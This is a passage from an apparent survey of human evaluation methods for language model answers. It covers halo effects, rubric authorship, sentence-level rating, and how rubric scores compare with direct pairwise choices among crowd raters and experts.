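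The halo effect is only partial, at least for qualities that raters can see. In CrowdRAG-25, the correlations between a pair's results on different questions ranged from 0.18 to 0.57, so workers often picked one answer as easier to follow and the other as more thorough. GPT-4o distinguished the qualities much less when judging the same pairs. Its answers to each question had an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.81 with its answers to the others.

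The halo effect can make a long form misleading. If a rater answers ten questions from one overall impression, the ten answers contain little more information than one, and an error that the impression hides will be missing from all of them. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters as partial remedies. Giving each question to a different rater would also prevent a rater's answer about tone from influencing their other answers, but it costs more, and a confident tone could still affect the answer about facts.

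Separate questions can also influence the overall verdict, an effect called priming. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from one group that had just checked the answers for errors and another that had never seen the error checklist. For almost every kind of error, the first group's overall scores tracked the errors more closely. The researchers conclude that the checklist changed what raters cared about.

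That is plausible, but the comparison is weakened because the same people in the first group marked the errors and gave the scores. Someone who thinks an answer is false will mark a factual error and also give a low score, whether or not the checklist prompted that judgment. A better test would compare both groups' scores with errors that a third group had marked.

If priming is real, developers can use it to emphasize what matters most. For example, a rater who has just looked up a drug dose may give it more weight in the overall choice. But researchers who want to know whether a checklist predicts what people would prefer anyway need overall preferences from people who haven't seen the list. Priming also has limits. In the emotional-support study, crowd raters filled in the form on endorsement and also rated helpfulness, but their helpfulness ratings barely distinguished the friend from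 the therapist.

### Who writes the criteria

Crowd raters can draw on an expert's knowledge only if the criteria include it. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for answers in their fields. They gave the same task to people who had used a dietitian or a tutor, and to GPT-4o. All of them wrote criteria after reading the prompt and could revise them after reading three answers.

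For a prompt about breakfast cereal and blood sugar, a dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber and for protein. A lay user's criterion was that suggested foods should be high in fiber, and GPT-4o's was that the explanation "includes potential cereal substitutions".

Only the dietitian's criterion would be much help to a crowd rater who knows nothing about nutrition. The rater can read the label on the box and compare three numbers. With the lay user's criterion, the rater has to decide how much fiber counts as high, and any answer that suggests another cereal satisfies GPT-4o's. The difference was even clearer for a prompt about Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The dietitians specified what to avoid, including high-fiber foods, lactose and processed foods. Lay users asked for foods that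 wouldn't cause flare-ups, which is the right goal but doesn't tell a crowd rater which foods those are.

The dietitians also noticed what the prompts left out. For a question about weight loss, three of the five wanted the model to ask for details such as how much weight the user hoped to lose and how quickly. The HealthBench physicians tended to disagree when this kind of context was missing, and someone without training may not notice its absence.

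Lay users asked for things that the experts overlooked, including bullet points, short answers, a plain-language summary and a price comparison. In mathematics they asked for diagrams, which none of the teachers mentioned, and they cared more than the teachers did about having the student's own mistake pointed out. A beginner is arguably a better judge than an expert of whether an explanation makes sense to beginners. Criteria written only by experts could therefore bring crowd raters closer to experts while making the labels a worse guide to what users need.

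Szymanski and colleagues didn't have anyone rate answers with the finished criteria, so the advantage of the dietitians' version has been argued for but not measured. Precise criteria also commit raters to one expert's opinion. One dietitian asked for at least 10% of the daily value of protein per serving, which in the United States is 5 of 50 grams, while another asked for at least 8 grams. A cereal with 6 grams meets only the first rule, so a crowd rater who follows that rule carefully will disagree with the second dietitian about the cereal.

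*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates how large such differences can be. Clinicians wrote separate rubrics for judging the output of Hyperscribe, an AI system that drafts medical notes. The researchers then compared the rubrics' rankings of the same notes using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. In the first four experiments, the median tau between two clinicians' rankings was 0.47 to 0.57, which means that, leaving ties aside, they put roughly three pairs in four in the same order. Rankings from rubrics written by a language model agreed less with the clinicians' rankings, with a tau of 0.34 to 0.44.

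In three later experiments, the model's rubrics matched a clinician's ranking (0.42 to 0.46) at least as well as another clinician's did (0.38 to 0.43). The model's rubrics had improved a little, but the clinicians had also begun to agree less, because most notes were now good and therefore harder to tell apart. Even a crowd rater who applied one clinician's rubric perfectly would therefore order more than a quarter of these pairs differently from another clinician.

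## Judging an answer sentence by sentence

A question such as "Is this answer accurate?" covers the whole answer, so the rater still has to search for errors, remember them and decide how much each one matters. Researchers can take over part of that work by splitting the answer into sentences, having raters judge each one and combining the ratings with a fixed rule.

### Cutting, rating and combining

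When raters choose which passages to mark, their marks are hard to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators highlight whatever they liked or disliked in pairs of answers. The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47), but their agreement on the exact passages was negligible. They may have disagreed less than this suggests, since nobody had asked them to mark every fault. Dividing the answer into sentences beforehand gives every rater the same units to judge. The rater usually sees the whole answer with one sentence highlighted, because they can't judge "it is safe for puppies too" without knowing what "it" is.

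Suppose an answer about flea treatment has six sentences, and only the fourth, which gives the dose, is false. Let $f_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. One rule takes the average over all $n$ sentences:

$$F_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

The other rule is that any error fails the answer, so the lowest rating decides:

$$F_{\text{any error}} = \min_i f_i = 0$$

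Padding an answer with true sentences raises its average. Six more about fleas would lift the score to 11/12, or 0.92, even though the dose would still be wrong. The average also gives every error the same weight. A second six-sentence answer with the right dose and two harmless slips scores 0.67 and ranks below the first, though a veterinarian would choose it. If any error fails an answer, both score 0 and can't be ranked.

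Rating each claim's importance would help, because a researcher could then give more weight to important claims, such as a dose. Annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) labelled claims for both importance and truth. Raters can also do the weighing themselves. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a method for judging translations, they mark each error and its severity and then give an overall score. These overall scores worked better than scores computed from the marked errors alone.

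The any-error rule also magnifies raters' mistakes. If a rater wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences, with errors independent across sentences, the chance of failing a flawless answer of $n$ sentences is $1 - 0.95^n$. That is 26% for six sentences and 46% for twelve, so longer answers fail more often even when every sentence is correct. Taking a majority vote of three such raters on each sentence before applying the rule lowers the six-sentence figure to about 4%.

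Merging sentence labels can also raise measured agreement. In *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026), annotators marked sentences in news articles that framed events in terms of time. Agreement rose when the researchers counted a frame as present in an article if the annotator had marked it in any sentence. Two annotators who mark the same frame in different sentences disagree about both sentences but agree that the frame is in the article.

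### Clause-by-clause ratings of summaries

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) made an influential case for judging summaries in small units in *LongEval*. They studied faithfulness, or whether the source text supports the claims in a summary. Their 120 summaries covered science fiction stories and biomedical articles and averaged a little over 200 words. Because many sentences contained several claims, they split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Three freelancers marked each clause as supported or not, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. Other freelancers rated each summary as a whole.

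Raters' scores for the same summary varied less when they were based on judgments of individual clauses than when raters scored the whole summary. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points for story summaries and from 11.8 to 7.3 for article summaries. For article summaries by models that could not copy long phrases from the source, it fell from 11.7 to 9.3.

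Some of that drop is arithmetic, because an average of many yes-or-no marks varies little even when the marks are poor. If a summary has about 23 clauses and raters mark at random, with an 80% chance of marking each clause as supported, the standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 23}$, or about 8 points. That is close to what Krishna and colleagues observed. The agreement on single clauses, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the articles, is better evidence that the raters were reading carefully. The whole-summary ratings have no matching kappa, so the study shows that skilled raters can agree well about clauses, but it is less clear that they agree better about clauses than about summaries. On average, both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

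### Six physicians and 300 medical answers

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the advantage extends beyond faithfulness. They took 100 patient questions from the health app K Health, each with one answer by physicians, one by GPT-4 and one by Meta's Llama 3.1. They hired six physicians with 3 to 15 years of patient care experience through the freelance platform Upwork, and each answer got ratings from three of them.

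Every physician rated their assigned answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence. They rated ten batches of whole answers, then eight batches of new answers by sentence, and then rated the same answers again using the other method. This kept one method from always coming first, although the physicians may have remembered some of their earlier ratings. When rating by sentence, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. Under both methods, they rated whether the text was medically correct, whether it was relevant to the question and whether it communicated risks. The researchers merged the five-point ratings into three levels.

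The table shows agreement among the physicians as Randolph's kappa, which treats every label as equally likely by chance.

| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

For the last column, an answer failed on correctness if any sentence was incorrect. It passed on relevance if at least one sentence was relevant, and on risks if at least one sentence was about a risk.

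Bologna and colleagues conclude that rating individual sentences improves agreement on correctness, as in *LongEval*, but that rating whole answers is better for relevance. They draw no firm conclusion about risks, where agreement was low throughout and the size of the gain depended on how the ratings were combined.

The result for correctness is weaker than it looks, because the physicians found so few errors. Across the three sources of answers, sentence-level correctness scores averaged about 0.97 out of 1. If that is roughly the share of favorable ratings, physicians who marked a random 97% of sentences correct would reach a kappa of 0.88 with two labels and 0.91 with three, close to the observed 0.90. Whole answers averaged 0.88, and random marking at that rate would give a kappa of about 0.68, slightly below the observed 0.74. The rise from 0.74 to 0.90 could therefore come entirely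 from physicians approving nearly every sentence. Part of the fall in relevance may have the same cause, since relevance scores were less lopsided for sentences than for whole answers. Fleiss' kappa, which *LongEval* reports, would help to settle this.

Rating sentence by sentence also changed which answers scored highest. The physician-written answers scored 0.78 on correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated by sentence. GPT-4's rose from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. The physicians' answers were also the shortest, averaging 106 tokens (words or parts of words), against 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for correctness. This is plausible, since medical doctors had curated the short answers, and raters in *Style Over Substance* also gave shorter correct answers lower marks for accuracy. But the raters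 may instead have marked down short answers for leaving something out, which they could not record when judging single sentences, and in that case 0.99 is too high.

Physicians took an average of 239 seconds to rate an answer as a whole and 460 seconds to rate it sentence by sentence. On seven-point scales, they rated the sentence-level task as more mentally demanding (4.50 against 4.00) and more effortful (4.83 against 4.00). They felt slightly more successful at it (6.33 against 6.00) and less frustrated (1.50 against 2.50). These differences are rough because there were only six physicians. They were about equally confident in their ratings under both methods.

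Rating three sentences instead of six cut the time to about that of rating a whole answer. The three-sentence scores correlated above 0.8 with the six-sentence scores and varied less between physicians than whole-answer ratings did, except on relevance. Krishna and colleagues had similarly found that scores based on half of a summary's clauses ranked summaries much as the full scores did (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30–40%.

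Checking a random sample of sentences works for estimating how good a model is across many answers, but it is risky for labelling one preference pair. If one sentence in a six-sentence answer is false, a rater who checks three at random will not see it half the time, and the answer will pass. Krishna and colleagues gave each rater a different random selection. With three such raters, the chance that none of them would see the false sentence drops to one in eight, though often only one or two would see it.

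### Facts, relevance and omissions

One K Health patient asked what causes ringworm. The physicians' answer ends with "Treatment usually consists of topical antifungal drugs." A physician can judge whether that is true without weighing the rest of the answer. Relevance is harder to judge from the sentence alone. The patient didn't ask about treatment but would probably want to know, and one extra sentence does no harm in an answer that includes the cause. One physician may call the sentence irrelevant and another relevant, even if both think the whole answer serves the patient well.

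Rating each sentence can miss omissions, because there may be no sentence to mark. Another patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane would affect a baby if she became pregnant, and the physicians' answer warned of severe birth defects. If someone deleted that warning, every remaining sentence could still be true, so the answer could get a perfect correctness score under both combination rules and still be dangerous. Rating risks by sentence doesn't solve this, because an answer that mentioned only a minor side effect would pass.

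Raters can sometimes judge a quality of a whole text, such as coherence, by marking specific faults where they occur. In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) first had three crowd workers rate the coherence of 100 long summaries on a five-point scale, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.19. They then defined specific faults, such as a character who appears without an introduction. Newly trained workers marked these faults in segments of a few sentences, with the earlier text in view. Alpha on whether there was a coherence fault rose to 0.59 for single sentences and 0.69 for segments. Three of the researchers, acting as experts, reached 0.77 and 0.90 on other summaries. The training, the named faults and the yes-or-no labels all changed along with the unit, so the smaller unit can't explain all of the improvement. The workers' marks were mostly right, but each worker missed many faults. Goyal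 and colleagues kept every worker's marks because a majority vote would have discarded real errors that only one worker had noticed.

Someone can also list in advance what a text should contain. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, broke reference summaries of news articles and conversations into single facts and had crowd workers check whether a new summary included each one. The workers' agreement (alpha) was about 0.75. Such a list makes an omission as easy to check as a false statement, but whoever writes it has to know what matters. The scores from these checks had almost no correlation with ratings from people who judged the summaries without a reference. Those people followed their general preferences, which favored longer summaries.

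The best compromise may be to judge each quality on a different unit of text. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers look for irrelevant or repetitive text, false statements and missing information. Two workers agreed about irrelevance and repetition on 83% of sub-sentences, about facts on 92% of sentences, and about missing information on 85% of whole answers. Since workers called 75% of the answers incomplete, chance would give about 62% agreement on the last question, so 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed more on each of these questions than on which answer was better, but none of the figures measures agreement with experts.

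### From physicians to crowd raters

All six human raters in *CQA-EVAL* were physicians, so its kappas measure how well experts agree with one another. The result would apply to crowd raters only if they could recognize a false sentence when they looked at it. Highlighting a sentence about a dose helps a rater who skimmed past it, but not one who doesn't know the safe dose.

Small units don't guarantee careful work either. Krishna and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge clauses from the story summaries, half of which contained planted errors. The workers were right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The task required no special knowledge, but the stories were about 5,200 words long, and most of the freelancers who answered a later questionnaire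 said they had to read the whole source. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the story sped up the freelancers' first few judgments but didn't improve their accuracy.

Crowd workers did much better with news articles and thorough training. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), workers judged each sentence of a summary against the article. They completed a tutorial and had to score above 85% on a test, and the researchers kept checking them with planted errors. The majority label of three workers matched one expert's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on 201 items, compared with 0.65 for three workers in earlier research. This is direct evidence of agreement with an expert, although the expert had the same article as the workers and needed little knowledge beyond it. A pilot with whole summaries produced lower agreement,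 but Pagnoni and colleagues did not report the figure or compare those ratings with an expert's. It is therefore unclear how much of the agreement came from judging single sentences and how much from the training.

Crowd raters would also need evidence to check each sentence against. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts with doctoral-level training checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields and reached only 60.8% accuracy on claims with known labels. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two new annotators received each claim together with the passage used for the original judgment, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of 50 claims. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures accuracy and the other agreement, and the claims differed. But finding the right evidence is probably much of the difficulty, and a crowd rater who has to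 search the medical literature for every sentence is unlikely to match a physician.

For sentence-level rating to work, each error must also lie within a single sentence. An answer may recommend one drug and, in a later sentence, a second drug that is safe alone but dangerous in combination with the first. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that sentence-level ratings may miss such errors.

Finally, the rule for combining sentence ratings has to preserve any gain in agreement with experts. The only non-physician rater in *CQA-EVAL* was a model, GPT-4o. On three-level ratings of correctness, it agreed with the physicians more when judging by sentence than when judging whole answers. When the researchers combined the sentence ratings into a pass or fail for each answer, it agreed with the physicians less than it had on whole answers, on all three qualities. Crowd raters might respond differently,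 but comparing them with experts only on single sentences would not reveal such a loss.

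## Rubric scores compared with direct choices between two answers

Raters who use a rubric usually score one answer at a time, and the preference comes from comparing the totals. Replacing direct choices with rubric scores therefore gives raters criteria but also stops them from comparing the answers side by side. If their agreement with experts falls, the criteria may be at fault, or they may have helped, but not enough to make up for losing the comparison.

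| | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| No detailed criteria | Rate the answer from 1 to 5 | Choose the better answer |
| Detailed criteria | Score the answer on each criterion | Check both answers against the criteria, then choose |

Scoring answers separately adds errors of its own. Suppose a crowd rater is strict on Monday and gives the better of two answers about flea treatment a 3, then is more lenient on Tuesday and gives the worse one a 4. The scores now favor the worse answer. If the rater had seen both answers together, they would have been equally strict with both. Short scales also produce ties, because a rater who finds one answer slightly better may still give both a 4. But comparing answers directly can draw attention to obvious differences, such as length, that may not matter.

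### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty legal tasks

*JudgmentBench* changes both things at once. In it, 51 American lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The tasks included rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favor and drafting questions for a first interview with a defendant.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality. Its instructions set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". This gave the researchers an intended ranking of the answers that didn't depend on either method of judging. They kept the levels close together so the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. When GPT-5.4 compared excellent answers with good ones, it preferred the excellent answer in only 69 of 100 pairs.

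For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each of the three levels and judged them by one method. With the rubric, the lawyer scored each answer on the 2 to 26 criteria that legal experts had written for that task. Answers gained points for required content and lost points for faults such as invented facts. With direct choices, the lawyer compared the answers in pairs and couldn't call a tie. Lawyers switched methods after every task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices in total.

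| Result | Direct choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single comparisons won by the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

In the first row, a tie between two rubric scores counts as half a win. The gap of 12.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

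A lawyer needed three judgments to rank three answers under either method, which took roughly 6 minutes by choosing and 14 minutes by scoring. A single preference pair would need one choice or two scores. That choice would probably take longer than 1.92 minutes, because the lawyers in the study saw each answer in two of their three comparisons and had less to read the second time.

### Why the two measures differ so much

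The advantage of direct choices appears very large when measured by rank correlation but modest when measured by win rate, although both measures use the same judgments. The win rate counts single comparisons. For the rank correlation, the researchers first pooled the judgments of everyone who used a method on a task, about 17 lawyers on average, and then checked the order of the three levels.

Pooling can turn a modest individual advantage into a reliable result. If each of 17 lawyers independently prefers the higher level with probability 0.669, the chance that a majority does so is

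$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, 0.669^{k}\, 0.331^{17-k} \approx 0.93$$

With a probability of 0.542, the same calculation gives only 0.64. The observed results were similar. Pooled choices put two levels in the right order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on which levels were compared, while pooled rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%.

The gap is even larger in rank correlation. With three levels and no ties, the correlation is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, and −0.5 or −1 for any other order. Random orders average 0, so 0.150 is only slightly better than chance.

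Adding more lawyers would push the correlation for direct choices closer to 1, as long as most lawyers prefer the higher level and their errors are independent. It might not improve the rubric scores at all. If lawyers using a rubric give good and excellent answers the same points on average, adding more lawyers would make the averages more precise but wouldn't separate the two kinds of answer.

Which figure to use depends on how many labels each pair receives. The rank correlations show roughly what to expect when a benchmark pools 17 experts per item. Preference datasets often have five or fewer labels per pair, so the difference between 67% and 54% is more realistic for them.

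### Length and seniority

In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level answer was also longer, so always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. The lawyers matched it only 66.9% of the time, which means they weren't simply choosing by length, though length may still have influenced them.

To test this, 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude wrote a longer version of the weaker one. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 500, the new version had about 1,500. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

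The researchers split the original advantage into a part associated with length, $L$, and a part due to everything else, $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving for the two parts gives $L = (0.703 - 0.437)/2 = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. The excellent answers beat chance by 0.203, and length is associated with 0.133 of that, or about 66% (95% interval: 44% to 94%). The calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it.

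The 66% doesn't measure bias, because an intermediate answer that has tripled in length may contain analysis that makes it the better answer, in which case the lawyers were right to switch. But at equal length, the model implies a win rate of only 57.0% for the excellent answers, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because all 300 pairs included an excellent answer and the follow-up covered only direct choices. Rubric scores might also have done worse at equal length, since longer answers have more room for required content. Still, direct choices may have a much smaller advantage where the better answer isn't usually the longer one.

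Results by seniority give another reason to doubt the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience chose the higher-level answer 74.3% of the time, but those with at least 20 years did so only 55.7% of the time. Direct choices also outperformed rubric scores by less in the senior group, by 5 points compared with 19. Only seven lawyers were that senior, so these differences may be due to chance. If not, either long practice makes lawyers worse at recognizing good work or, as seems more likely, the instructions to Claude produced something other than what senior lawyers consider quality. Senior lawyers may, for instance, prefer shorter answers.

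### What the rubrics missed

Total rubric scores varied a good deal, but individual criteria seldom distinguished one level of answer quality from another. On criteria that awarded points, excellent and intermediate answers received the same points in 75.4% of comparisons. The excellent answer received more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. These comparisons combine scores from different lawyers, some of whom may have been stricter than others, which would hide some real differences.

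The rubrics came from an existing benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, so they were not designed to measure the six qualities varied in the study. Still, 67 of 84 sampled criteria corresponded to at least one of the six, mostly completeness. For example, if all three answers mention a notice period, all three earn the point, even if only one explains what happens when the client misses it. A rubric with criteria for depth and judgment might have come closer to the intended order.

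Eight AI judges also did better when choosing directly. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 89.0% with direct choices and 46.5% with rubric scores. Deductions partly explain GPT-5.4's weaker results with rubric scores, since it took an average of 1.9 points off intermediate answers but 3.0 off excellent ones. Ignoring deductions raised the share of tasks on which it scored excellent answers above intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. The lawyers' share rose only from 57% to 63%, so deductions don't explain most of their result.

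The researchers suggest two other explanations. People may find it easier to compare two things than to place one on an absolute scale, and experienced lawyers may recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance. The study can't separate these explanations from a poor fit between the rubrics and the six qualities. It also included no lay raters, who could gain much more than lawyers from having the requirements written down.

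The researchers still recommend rubrics as a diagnostic tool. Unlike a bare choice, rubric scores can show that both answers were bad, and where. If every answer to a task fails the criterion about the notice period, a developer knows what to fix, even though that criterion doesn't help rank the answers. Someone who disputes a result can also check it criterion by criterion. These are good reasons to collect rubric scores, but not to substitute their totals for preferences.

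### Scoring alone or comparing

Three other projects changed how people judged without changing the criteria, so they test the effect of comparison more directly.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave annotators no detailed criteria for either scoring answers or choosing between them. They asked 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge the "quality" of answers and deliberately left the word undefined. The answers came from 720 preference pairs in a dataset that Bai and colleagues had released. Each student scored single answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same answers in pairs. Two students judged every item.

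In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used criteria in a similar task. They judged messages that answered a worry about vaccines by appealing to an opinion the reader already held, such as strong support for the military. Five criteria defined a good message, including that it had to answer the worry fully and accept the opinion as true. The researchers randomly assigned the workers either to give each message one score from 1 to 5 or to choose the better of two messages.

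In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five specialists for each of three types. They rated brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality from 1 to 5, then compared pairs of paintings on the same five qualities, using the same written guides.

The table shows how well raters in each project agreed about which item was better. For the single scores, the researchers treated the item with the higher score as the rater's preference.

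| Study | Raters | Measure | From single scores | Direct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Graduate students | Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Stureborg and colleagues | Crowd workers | Same preference | 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Painting specialists | Fleiss' kappa | 0.306 | 0.373 |

Agreement is higher with direct choices each time, but only slightly for the students. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.38 with single scores and 0.40 with direct choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices are more reliable, and they report weighted kappas of 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for choices. Those two figures don't show that single ratings are better, because the first measures agreement on the score of one answer and the second measures agreement on which answer is better and by how much.

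The students' judgments matched more often when they chose directly between two answers than when they scored them, but they also picked opposite winners more often (19% of pairs, compared with 14%). If a tie from either student counts as compatible with any choice, agreement was therefore 81% for direct choices and 86% for scores.

Ties also account for some of the gap among the crowd workers. Scoring produced ties on 19.5% of pairs, compared with 8.5% for direct choices. If a share $t$ of labels are ties and the rest are split evenly between the two messages, chance agreement is

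$$P_e = t^2 + \frac{(1-t)^2}{2}$$

Estimated chance agreement is 36% for scoring and 43% for choosing, so chance could account for about half of the 13-point gap. Agreement beyond chance would still be twice as high for direct choices (about 0.26) as for scoring (about 0.13). Stureborg and colleagues later reached 73.2% agreement on direct choices, but they used only the most accurate 8% of their workers, paid them more and gave them regular feedback. The further 16-point rise therefore can't be credited to comparing messages side by side.

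Even experts used the scale very differently in the painting study. One specialist gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10% of the time and another 81%, although all of them had seen reference paintings for each score. Comparing two paintings doesn't require a shared idea of what a 5 means. This may be why comparison had the greatest advantage for overall quality and artistic conception and the smallest for coloration, where the guides are arguably easier to apply.

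Zhao and colleagues also turned each specialist's judgments into a full ranking. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. However, the rankings used far more comparisons than ratings, and the specialists spent about 108 hours comparing paintings and 7 hours rating them. They also always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. The researchers report that comparison still had an advantage when they equalized the number of judgments, but they could not rule out the effect of familiarity.

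Comparisons can't always replace ratings, because comparing 50 paintings shows which is best but not whether it is any good. The team therefore ranked the paintings by the choices, then placed them on the 1–5 scale using the ratings that the specialists closely agreed on.

None of these projects compared crowd labels with an expert's, so they show only that raters tend to agree with one another somewhat more when they choose directly between two answers. Individual students gave the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time. Two different students making direct choices agreed about as often (59%), although they contradicted each other outright more often than a single student did across formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that scoring and choosing may measure different things. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain the result, but testing that would require students to repeat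 the same format. Either way, an expert reference built from choices may favor crowd raters who choose over those who score.

### Criteria for raters who still choose

Researchers can isolate the effect of criteria by giving them to raters who still see both answers and still choose one. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators worked under three of the four conditions in the table that opens this section. They marked errors in one translation at a time using a detailed list of error types and severities, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two translations without marking errors. For the conditions with error marking, the researchers calculated a score from the errors and treated the translation with the better score as the winner. The table gives the translators'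 agreement on the winner, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Condition | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Error marking, one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Error marking, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choice without error marking | 0.238 | 0.240 |

The middle row suggests that detailed criteria increase agreement. When translators saw both translations, marking errors raised agreement by 0.013 for Chinese to English and by 0.119 for English to German. When they marked errors, seeing both translations raised it by 0.033 and 0.124, respectively. The first and last rows alone would suggest that detailed criteria slightly reduce agreement.

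Part of the reason is that translators don't always notice the same error twice. When an error appeared in both Chinese-to-English translations, they marked it consistently 27% of the time if they worked on one translation at a time, and 68% of the time if they saw the two side by side. An error marked in only one translation makes the other look better than it is. The same could happen with a rubric if a rater notices a wrong dose in one answer but misses it in the other.

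These results are tentative. The gains in agreement were not statistically significant, and the translators had marked errors in single translations for a different project, a year before the other two conditions were run. Song and colleagues suggest that crowd workers might gain more than experts from seeing translations side by side, but they didn't test this. The translators also never gave single translations an overall score without marking errors, so the study can't show whether criteria help more or less when people judge answers separately.

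*LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024), a project at the company Contextual AI, reports the largest gain. Fifteen experienced contract annotators judged answers to 20 queries and always finished by choosing between two answers. One group received no guidance. Another first assessed each answer against a five-point quality specification. The last group first answered four to eight yes-or-no tests that four experienced annotators had written for each query. The tests checked whether the answers were accurate and whether the retrieved documents supported them.

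| Step before the choice | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0.04 |
| General quality specification | 80% | 0.32 |
| Yes-or-no tests for the query | 86% | 0.52 |

With a kappa of 0.04, the 71% agreement is probably little better than chance. If each group had five members and "agreement" means the average share who sided with the majority, people tossing coins would reach about 69%. The rise to 0.52 is large, but the sample was only 20 queries, and the company was testing its own approach.

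Annotators chose the answer that passed more tests 89% of the time. This suggests that the tests guided their choices, although the test results and the choices could both reflect the same opinion of the answers. In the other 11% of cases, annotators could overrule the count, for instance if an answer passed several minor tests but failed the most important one. A fixed scoring rule doesn't allow that unless someone has chosen suitable weights beforehand.

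*JudgmentBench* also proposes using rubrics to guide a direct choice between two answers. Crowd raters seem the most likely to benefit, because the criteria can supply facts they lack and seeing both answers makes it easier to apply each criterion evenly. But the annotators in *LMUnit* had passed a qualification process for their subjects, and nobody compared their choices with an independent expert's.

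## Turning answers on several criteria into one preference

A reward model needs one winner per pair, so a rater's answers on several criteria have to become a single choice. The annotators in *LMUnit* made that choice themselves. Projects that collect only the separate answers need a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can determine the winner even when everyone agrees on the answers.

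### Four rules for the same answers

Suppose a pet owner asks how to get rid of fleas. Answer A covers the dog, its bedding and the carpets, but wrongly claims that fleas always die out indoors in winter. Answer B is accurate but covers only the dog. A rater marks A as more helpful, B as more truthful and the two as equally harmless.

Let $d_k$ be 1 if A is better on criterion $k$, −1 if B is better and 0 if they tie. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum is

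$$S(w) = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

and A wins if it is positive. With weights of 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for truthfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the sum is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so A wins. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, it is −0.2, and B wins by the same margin.

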